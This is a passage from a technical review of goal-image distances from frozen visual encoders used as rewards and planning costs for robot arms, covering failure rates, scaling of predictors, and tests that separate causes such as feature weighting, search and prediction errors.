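In these trials, a frozen encoder's goal distance succeeded in rooms the system had never seen. The scores follow a pattern similar to the Meta-World results, perfect when only the arm has to match the goal image and lower when an object is involved. The lower scores reflect the difficulty of grasping rather than a fault in the reward, since Octo has no goal-distance reward and shows the same drop from reaching to grasping.

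Assran and colleagues attribute the missed grasps to imprecise actions. The gripper usually holds the cup by putting one finger inside the rim, so a small error makes it miss. It can grip the box in more ways, but the fingers have to open wide enough. In the reaching examples they plotted, the hand ended within 4 cm of its target. An error of that size is acceptable for reaching but would often make a grasp fail.

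The imprecision could come from the encoder distance, the predictor or the search. Assran and colleagues mapped the planner's cost for one reaching task, in which the correct move was 10 cm along one axis. The cost was lowest for a move of about 5 cm in the right direction. A planner that takes a new image and replans after every move can cover the remaining distance later. But because the map uses predicted outcomes, it doesn't show whether the predictor overestimated how far the arm would travel or the encoder distance had its minimum in the wrong place. Measuring the encoder distance to the goal from photographs taken after real 5 cm and 10 cm moves would distinguish between these explanations.

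A second planner, built on the video generator Cosmos, also minimised a distance to the goal image, in its own embedding space. It reached its target in 80% of trials but grasped the box in only 20% and the cup in none. These failures are weak evidence that the distance was at fault, because the planner took four minutes per action and considered only a tenth as many candidates as the first planner.

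Yin, Ou and colleagues (2026) have since repeated part of the test in *Four Logged Interactions for Control of New Shapes*, running the released V-JEPA 2-AC on their own Franka arm. It reached 7 of 10 points and grasped the cup in 4 of 10 trials. They also tried a vision-language model that writes its movements directly and computes no goal distance. After practising on seven photographs of the scene, it reached 7 points and grasped the cup 3 times. Ten trials per task are too few to establish small differences, but again a controller without a goal-distance reward failed to grasp the cup about as often.

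### Why placing an object took three pictures

For pick-and-place tasks, Assran and colleagues gave V-JEPA 2-AC two intermediate goal images as well as the final one. The first shows the gripper holding the object, and the second shows the object near its destination. The planner followed a fixed schedule, working towards the first image for 4 steps, the second for 10 and the final one for 4.

Suppose a cup is on the left of the table and the final goal image shows both the cup and the gripper on the right. Given only that image, a planner that looks one step ahead could lower the distance by moving the empty gripper to the right. Reaching for the cup moves the gripper left and may raise the distance. If the planner is first given an image of the gripper around the cup, moving left lowers the distance. Carrying the cup to the right then lowers the distance to the next image. At each stage,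 matching the arm's position also advances the task, as with the targets on recorded routes in Meta-World and the mazes.

The need for intermediate images suggests that distance to the final image doesn't supply the order of the steps. It doesn't show that the encoder gives the cup too little weight, because even a distance that weighted the cup heavily wouldn't lead a one-step planner to reach for it. The cup doesn't move until the gripper has closed. Assran and colleagues list pick-and-place without intermediate images as a task that requires longer planning, which they say is difficult because prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

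The pictures also make the method less convenient. Someone has to photograph the gripper holding the object at its starting place, and that picture no longer matches the task if the object starts elsewhere. Assran and colleagues count the reliance on goal images as a limitation and suggest that language may often be a more natural way to give a robot its task.

The planner picked up and placed the box in 13 of 20 trials but completed the grasping task with it in only 5 of 20. A simple account of the failures doesn't explain this difference, because placing a box normally begins with a grasp. The starting poses and object positions varied, so the grasping trials may have been harder. The grasping rate therefore doesn't establish a fixed limit on what the arm could do with the box.

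### One picture and a larger predictor

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) gave a physical Franka arm only the final goal image, which the earlier trials had avoided doing. They used a frozen encoder from V-JEPA 2.1, a later version of V-JEPA 2, and they trained predictors of eight sizes on about 2.9 million recordings from 12 kinds of robot. The encoder, cost function and planner settings stayed the same, so differences between the rows below reflect the predictor and its training.

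| Predictor parameters | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 million | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| 50 million | 30% | 8% | 13% |
| 100 million | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| 300 million | 37% | 18% | 17% |
| 1 billion | 50% | 24% | 10% |
| 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| 4 billion | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Success at grasping more than doubled, and success at lifting rose from almost nothing to half, with the same goal distance. This is the clearest evidence from a physical robot that many grasping and lifting failures did not come from the reward. Zholus and colleagues observed that the smaller models often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, while models with at least 2 billion parameters kept it closed. The goal distance was evidently enough to distinguish a held object from a dropped one once the predictor could predict the drop.

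Picking and placing improved much less, from 17% to 27%, or about three more successes in 30 episodes per model. V-JEPA 2-AC had succeeded in 65% to 80% of its trials using three goal images and a predictor less than a twentieth the size of the largest one here. The comparison is rough because the encoders, objects and laboratories differ, but it is consistent with the intermediate goal images helping in a way that a better predictor doesn't.

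They may have made the distance a better guide toward the goal, or they may just have shortened the task. RoboJEPA's planner looked five steps ahead in 20-step episodes, which was too short to cover a whole pick-and-place. The distance itself could also be weak at long range, since in *Slot-JEPA*'s simulated tests the V-JEPA 2.1 distance gave little guidance far from the goal, and the planner that used it never succeeded at placing an object.

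Zholus and colleagues also ran a simulated test of the case where the arm is in the right place but the object has not been moved. The robot had to push an object 10 to 15 cm across a counter, and its arm had the same pose in the starting view and the goal image. To succeed, the planner had to lower the arm, push the object and raise the arm again, which meant temporarily moving the arm away from its goal pose. No model trained with less than about 10²² arithmetic operations succeeded. Above that threshold, models of every size that was trained that far began to succeed.

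A planner that uses a frozen encoder's distance can therefore get out of this state if the predictor is good enough and the plan long enough. The test favours the object, because the arm contributes nothing to the difference between start and goal. Success was also easy, since any movement of the object towards its target counted.

### Failures without a recorded goal distance

Nobody seems to have published a failed trial on a physical robot in which a frozen encoder measured a small distance between the final view and the goal image, which would indicate a false match. Papers usually give the number of successes and sometimes describe the failures, but omit this distance, even though the planner has already encoded both images and could easily save it.

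Replacing the goal distance with another planning objective can give indirect evidence about the distance. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) reports trials of five tasks on a small, inexpensive six-jointed arm, using a frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder and predictors adapted to the arm with 200 recordings. A planner that minimised the distance to a goal image completed 60 of 100 trials, and one that used a learned score for candidate actions completed 85. The predictor used with the learned score was also trained differently, so the 25 additional successes can't all be credited to the score. The 60 successes still show that the plain distance can guide such an arm through most of its trials.

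*Traj-LeWM* (2026) reports a similar comparison with a task-trained encoder. On 20 short movements, a Franka arm succeeded in 10 trials with LeWM's usual cost function and in 14 with one that also scored the path. The goals came from recordings of the arm handling objects, 1.5 seconds after the start. But a trial counted as a success if the arm avoided collisions and its seven joint angles came close enough to those in the recording, even if it had not moved the object.

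## How often the failures occur and what the tests say about causes

The table collects the main rates from the cases so far.

| Study | Encoder | Setting | Counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | CLIP | Mixed recordings from a simulated kitchen | Wrong frames among the 25 ranked highest | 23% with same-scene goal images, 63% with internet images |
| Ma and colleagues | VIP | Same kitchen, exact simulator | Failed planning runs | About 70%, or 56% with the largest search |
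| Ma and colleagues | VIP, CLIP | Demonstrations on a physical arm | Steps at which the goal distance rose | 24%, 44% |
| Li and colleagues | R3M, VIP | 24 simulated tasks | Failed runs after learning | 89%, 88% |
| Sakib and colleagues | DINOv2 | Six Meta-World object tasks, exact simulator | Failed episodes | 100% |
| Sakib and colleagues | Four frozen encoders, LeWM and raw pixels | Corridor maze, six hops from the goal | Wrongly ranked pairs of states | 35–48% |
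| Mylonas and Spyropoulos | I-JEPA | Room across a wall from the goal | Wrongly ranked pairs of states | 52% |
| Shen and colleagues | DINOv2 | Two-Room, goals 100 steps away | Failed episodes | 35% |
| Jia and colleagues | DINOv2 | Push-T, goals 30 and 60 steps away | Failures in which another plan scored at least as well as a known solution | 15%, about half |
| Assran and colleagues | V-JEPA 2 | Physical arms in two laboratories | Failed trials | 0% for reaching, 35% for grasping a cup, 75% for grasping a box |

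An average of these rates would mean little because the studies counted different things, such as wrong frames, steps in a recording and whole episodes. Errors in one of these don't necessarily lead to errors in another. For example, VIP's distance rose at 24% of the steps in the robot demonstrations, but policies trained with its reward completed 34 of 40 attempts.

The failure rate also depends on which tasks are included. Sakib and colleagues' 100% rate covers six tasks that require moving an object. Including their two control tasks, closing a drawer and reaching behind a wall, would lower it to about 75% with the same encoder and planner.

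The task-trained LeWM also tended to succeed less often when the goal was more hops away. Across 20 combinations of environment and goal distance, Sakib and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.90 between the number of hops and the success rate. An encoder's failure rate therefore applies only to the goal distances at which it was measured.

### Measured rates and single examples

Plateaus and wrong directions are the best-measured failures, because a ranking test needs only recorded frames and true positions. The rate of false matches has been measured in the retrieved kitchen frames and, more loosely, in Push-T. The Push-T figure is more relevant to planning because the planner's search produced the competing plans.

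No study has counted how often a frozen general-purpose encoder leads a robot to match the arm's pose and leave the object untouched. Jia and colleagues' separate counts for the hand and the object set an upper limit. On Push-T goals 30 steps away, the block was out of place in 17 of 96 episodes, so the disc reached its goal position without the block in at most 18% of them. In their short Meta-World tasks, the limit for the DINO-WM model is 32 of 112, or 29%. Both limits come from short tasks and may not hold for longer ones. Anywhere from none to all of Sakib and colleagues' 72 failures could be of this kind.

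Most of the evidence for local minima consists of individual distance curves and maps. There is no published example of a false match on a physical robot with the goal distance recorded.

### Observations that separate the causes

A failed episode could have any of six causes. Each predicts something that the others don't, or at least don't predict as directly.

| Candidate cause | Observation that would point to it |
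|---|---|
| The embedding lacks the object's position | No readout can recover the position from the embedding |
| The position is there but has too little weight | A readout recovers it, yet moving the object hardly changes the goal distance |
| The training footage favoured hands | Encoders that never saw such footage don't have the problem |
| Comparing images doesn't reveal walls or the order of steps | The same encoder and planner succeed with a target a few moves away |
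| The search finds errors in the score | Success falls when only the number of candidate plans rises |
| The predictor is wrong | The same score works when an exact simulator supplies the outcomes |

Several causes can act in the same episode, so finding one does not rule out the rest.

### Missing information or too little weight

Linear readouts recovered the object's position in Meta-World and Push-T from embeddings whose distances hardly reflected it. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain how this can happen in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*. They split an embedding into its principal directions, which are uncorrelated. A direction with variance λ adds an average of 2λ to the squared distance between two randomly chosen embeddings, a contribution they call the direction's metric leverage. A readout can scale up a low-variance direction by any factor,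 but the goal distance does not rescale any direction.

Suppose an embedding has two independent numbers, one for the arm, with variance 1, and one for the object, with variance 0.25. A readout recovers the object's position perfectly by doubling the second number, but the object accounts for only 20% of the average squared embedding distance between two scenes. If both numbers are normally distributed, that squared distance has a correlation of only 0.24 with the object's squared displacement.

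Hu and colleagues tested whether this matters for planning by retraining LeWM in two ways, both with the simulator's true state as a label. Their method, SCALE, adds a training term that makes embedding distances correlate with differences in the true state. The control adds a small network that predicts the state from the embedding, which makes the state easier to read out but doesn't tie it to distance. They also tested DINO-WM, which uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder. The goals were 25 steps away, and the success rates below are averages over five search sizes.

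| | | LeWM | Readout control | SCALE | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | Readout accuracy (R²) | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| | Rank correlation of distances | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| | Success | 63.9% | 69.1% | 68.3% | 51.7% |
| Cube | Readout accuracy (R²) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| | Rank correlation of distances | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| | Success | 64.3% | 68.4% | 70.8% | 62.5% |
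| Two-Room | Readout accuracy (R²) | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 | Over 0.99 |
| | Rank correlation of distances | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| | Success | 82.5% | 83.3% | 92.7% | 98.2% |

Two-Room gives the clearest support for the weight explanation. The dot's position was already easy to read from LeWM's embedding, and the control raised success by less than one point, while SCALE raised it by ten. On Push-T the control did as well as SCALE, although its distances still correlated poorly with the true state. Hu and colleagues suggest that more precise information about the block's pose helped there.

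The results provide less evidence about how much the arm counts in the distance relative to the object. SCALE weights every standardised number in the state description equally, and on Cube six of the nine numbers describe the gripper, so the gripper accounts for about two thirds of the target distance. SCALE makes the distance reflect the whole state better without favouring the part the task is about.

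DINO-WM's result on Push-T is some of the best evidence that information can also be missing from the features. Its distances correlated well with the true state, but it had the lowest success rate. One explanation is that its features may encode the block's angle poorly, and the task requires the robot to get that angle right. Hu and colleagues describe the angle by its sine and cosine, and a linear readout recovered the sine with an R² of only 0.59 from DINOv2 features, compared with 0.87 from LeWM's. A small nonlinear network did no better. DINO-WM's prediction errors on Push-T were also about eight times LeWM's, relative to the spread of each model's embeddings. But these errors did not change the ranking of plans much more than LeWM's did, so they may not explain the whole gap.

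### Keeping only the predictable part

Jang and Ryoo left LeWM's encoder, predictor and search unchanged but measured the distance to the goal only along the most predictable directions of the embedding. To find these directions, they fitted a matrix A that predicts the next embedding from the current one without using the action. LeWM's training pushes every direction towards a variance of 1. If a direction keeps a fraction λ of its value from one step to the next, the rest of its variance, 1 − λ², must come from changes that A can't predict. This unpredictable share is 2% for λ = 0.99 and 75% for λ = 0.5. Jang and Ryoo used separate test episodes to choose how many directions to keep.

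With plans twice the usual length, keeping only selected directions of the embedding raised success from 60% to 96.7% on Two-Room and from 42% to 96.7% on a small U-shaped maze. Success rose by 15.3 points on PointMaze-Medium. Keeping the same number of random directions gave no comparable gain, so the choice of directions mattered. On these tasks the embedding contained enough information to reach the goal, but the other directions obscured it in the distance calculation. This is further evidence against the idea that comparing whole images inherently fails when there are walls.

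The method brought no clear gain on Push-T, Cube or Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm. The Push-T result is a little surprising if the main problem there was the disc's weight in the distance. An untouched block stays in place, so its position should be among the most predictable parts of the embedding. Jang and Ryoo note that their assumptions may break down when objects touch, and that their method can't repair a poor predictor or missing information. Any of these could explain the lack of a gain.

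The projection may not work for general-purpose encoders such as DINOv2 or CLIP, because they were trained without the loss term that pushes LeWM's embeddings toward a Gaussian distribution. When Jang and Ryoo retrained LeWM without that term, success on Two-Room was 52% with or without the projection.

### Marking the object with a mask

Another way to give the object more weight is to mark its pixels for the robot. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *General and Efficient Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning using Object-Agnostic Masks*, gave a policy the camera image together with a mask, a black-and-white image that marks the target object and changes at every step. They also tested a reward based on the size of the mask. If the mask covers a share m of the image, the reward is

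R = 2 / (1 + e^(−10m)) − 1

The reward is 0.05 when the mask covers 1% of the image and 0.46 when it covers 10%. The camera is mounted on the robot, so the mask grows as the robot approaches the object.

*Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies given perfect masks in simulation reached the target in 99.9% of trials, including trials with objects they had not seen in training. It also reports a 99% success rate for reaching with two types of arm.

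These results fit the weight explanation but hardly test it, because reaching an object doesn't require moving it and a camera near the gripper sees little of the arm. In the main comparison with goal images, Shahriar and colleagues also trained all the policies with the true distance to the object as the reward, so the comparison doesn't involve the distance between embeddings. It shows which description of the goal is easier for a policy to use.

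A mask also doesn't show whether the task is done. If the task is to lift an apple, the mask-size reward can be just as high when the camera is close to an apple still on the table. Shahriar and colleagues did train policies to pick up objects, but success also required lifting the object 30 cm. With a fixed camera and a visible arm, Liu and Ding gained only two of 21 placement tasks by comparing the object's patches instead of all patches. This suggests that marking the object is not enough without a good measure of where it should go.

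### Footage, objectives and fine-tuning

The arm already has more weight than the object in raw pixels, but Li and colleagues got better results by erasing people, which suggests that footage of hands can make the imbalance worse.

An earlier study suggests the opposite. In *Manipulate by Seeing*, Wang, Dasari and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned R3M on demonstrations that people recorded with a camera mounted on a hand-held grabber. The physical robot later used the same tool and view. In training, the distance to the goal had to be smaller after the demonstrated action than after randomly chosen actions. On the robot, the planner predicted the outcomes of random actions and chose the action with the smallest predicted distance to the goal.

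| Success in 20 trials | Push | Pick and place | Open door | Turn knob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned distance, starting from R3M | 85% | 60% | 55% | 40% |
| Learned distance, starting from ImageNet | 40% | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Behaviour cloning | 70% | 30% | 40% | 20% |

The version pretrained on human video did better on every task than the version pretrained on ImageNet photographs, though some of the differences amount to only a few trials. The human video did no visible harm, at least after fine-tuning. The camera view contained a grabber in both training and testing, so a bias towards the look of human hands may have had little chance to affect the results.

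The study includes no trials with R3M's original frozen distance, so it can't show how much the fine-tuning repaired. Wang and colleagues report that R3M often had trouble detecting small shifts of the gripper relative to the knob. That would mean information is missing, which changing the weights in the distance formula would not fix.

The training objective also matters when the data and network stay the same. In *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned SigLIP2, a successor of SigLIP, on 132 Meta-World demonstrations with several objectives. They tested the results on pairs of states from random and poor attempts at three tasks not used in training. The original frozen SigLIP2 ordered 46.9% of the pairs correctly, slightly below chance. A simple objective that trains the model to score later frames above earlier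 ones raised this to 68.9%. An R3M-style objective reached 66.4%, and versions of VIP's objective reached 56–58%.

The goals in this comparison were text, so the 46.9% reflects how well SigLIP2 matches pictures to instructions such as "open the drawer", and is not a failure rate for goal images. VIP had clearly beaten R3M as a reward in the simulated kitchen, but the order was reversed here, with written goals and a different network. VIP's advantage in the kitchen may depend on the type of goal or on how much training data the encoder had.

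### Walls, detours and possible routes

Performance improved when planners aimed for nearby targets on recorded routes, which supports the view that a distant goal image is a poor guide to the order of steps. *Aim Short to Reach Far* also gives a mathematical example in which scoring by distance to the goal leaves a planner stuck even though all its predictions are perfect, so a better predictor alone can't solve every such case.

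A distance that ranks the object's progress more accurately doesn't necessarily solve more goals either. Sakib and colleagues rebuilt a competing method that measures distance by the number of links in a network of similar recorded frames. Its distance ordered 71.5% of Push-T pairs correctly by the block's progress, compared with 64.9% for their own network of frames. But the competing method solved 11% of goals 150 steps away, while theirs solved 71%. About two thirds of the links on the competing method's routes moved the block by more than 15 pixels without a recorded push, so the disc couldn't follow them.

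A distance learned from attempts can reflect the need for a detour, which comparing two unprocessed images may not reveal. Wang and colleagues placed an obstacle between an object and its target and recorded 100 demonstrations, half passing on the left and half on the right. Their learned distance guided the robot around the obstacle in 95% of trials, although the planner looked only one step ahead. Behaviour cloning succeeded in none, because it averaged the two directions and pushed straight into the obstacle. The adapter of Mylonas and Spyropoulos had a similar effect in simulated rooms.

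### Search errors and prediction errors

More search lowered success in the simulated kitchen for R3M and the ImageNet ResNet but raised it for VIP. Hu and colleagues tested DINO-WM, which uses DINOv2, with 30 to 9,000 plans per decision. It did better with the largest search than with the smallest on all five tasks, with success rising from 23% to 70% on Push-T and from 51% to 70% on Cube. The goals were only 25 steps away, and encoder distance usually guides planning better at short range. More search is therefore harmful only if it can find misleading plans, and whether it can depends on the encoder, the predictor and how far away the goal is.

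A high average correlation doesn't guarantee that such plans are absent. Hu and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse the chosen plan can be than the best plan in a batch. Measure each plan's error as the squared difference between its final state and the goal state. If the predictions are exact, the chosen plan's error exceeds the best plan's by at most

2s · √(M(1 − ρ))

where M is the number of plans, s is the standard deviation of their errors, and ρ is the correlation between those errors and the squared goal distances. To guarantee that the excess stays within one standard deviation, ρ must be at least 0.992 for 32 plans and 0.9992 for 300. This is a worst case, and planners usually do much better. But it illustrates why a single badly misranked plan among hundreds can decide what the robot does while barely changing the correlation.

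Prediction errors can also cause failures. The 72 failures in Meta-World occurred with an exact simulator, which makes no prediction errors, so the predictor can't have caused them. Results with Sakib and colleagues' learned cost function and RoboJEPA's larger predictors show that the predictor does matter in other settings.

### Counting the wrong outcome separately

Training two copies of a policy, one on the suspect reward and one on the true reward, can show whether the suspect reward causes a particular failure. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test Robometer, a network trained to judge from video whether a robot has followed an instruction. Robometer's score is not a goal distance, but the design would also work for one.

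The robot had to open the middle drawer. Luo and colleagues counted an episode as a wrong-object failure if the robot failed the task and opened the upper drawer further instead. They trained five copies of the same starting policy on Robometer's score and five on the simulator's record of task completion, then tested all ten on the same 512 starting situations.

| | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
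| Starting policy | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Change after training on Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points |
| Change after training on true completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points |

Training on Robometer produced 9.2 points more wrong-object failures than training on the true reward, with an uncertainty of 3.8 points. Someone watching only the success rate would have concluded that training was going well. In trials on a physical arm, the Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer 24.2% of the time, compared with 10.0% for the other policies, although their success rates were similar.

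Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that limits how far a policy moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, training multiplies the frequency of each outcome by exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β sets the strength of the limit, and then rescales the frequencies to add up to 1. For example, a starting policy might produce 10% successes with reward 0.9, 10% false matches with reward 0.8, and 80% other failures with reward 0.2. With β = 0.5, training raises successes to 26% and false matches to 22%. False matches more than double, despite earning less reward than successes, because they earn much more than the other failures.

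A failure should become more common during training if its average reward is higher than that of the outcomes it can replace. Checking this takes only one batch of episodes from the starting policy. The prediction held in all nine of Luo and colleagues' main comparisons, and in seven of them they had made it before training.

For a frozen encoder, the test would count episodes in which the arm ends close to its goal pose but the object has not moved. If these became more common after training on the goal distance but not after training on true completion, the reward would be the cause, because the usual alternatives, such as poor exploration or a weak policy network, would affect both groups equally. In Meta-World, moving only the arm to its goal pose would remove roughly three quarters of the squared distance. If the starting policy removes less than that in an average episode, the check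 predicts that training on the distance will make this failure more common.

The same design could test a remedy. Luo and colleagues returned every object not mentioned in the instruction to its starting place, rendered the scene again, and used Robometer's score of the new images as the reward. The extra wrong-object failures disappeared. For a goal distance, one would similarly render the current and goal scenes with the arm in the same fixed pose, so that moving the arm alone would not change the reward. Liu and Ding's placement tests give some reason to expect an improvement, since the full DINOv3 distance solved more tasks with the arm hidden.
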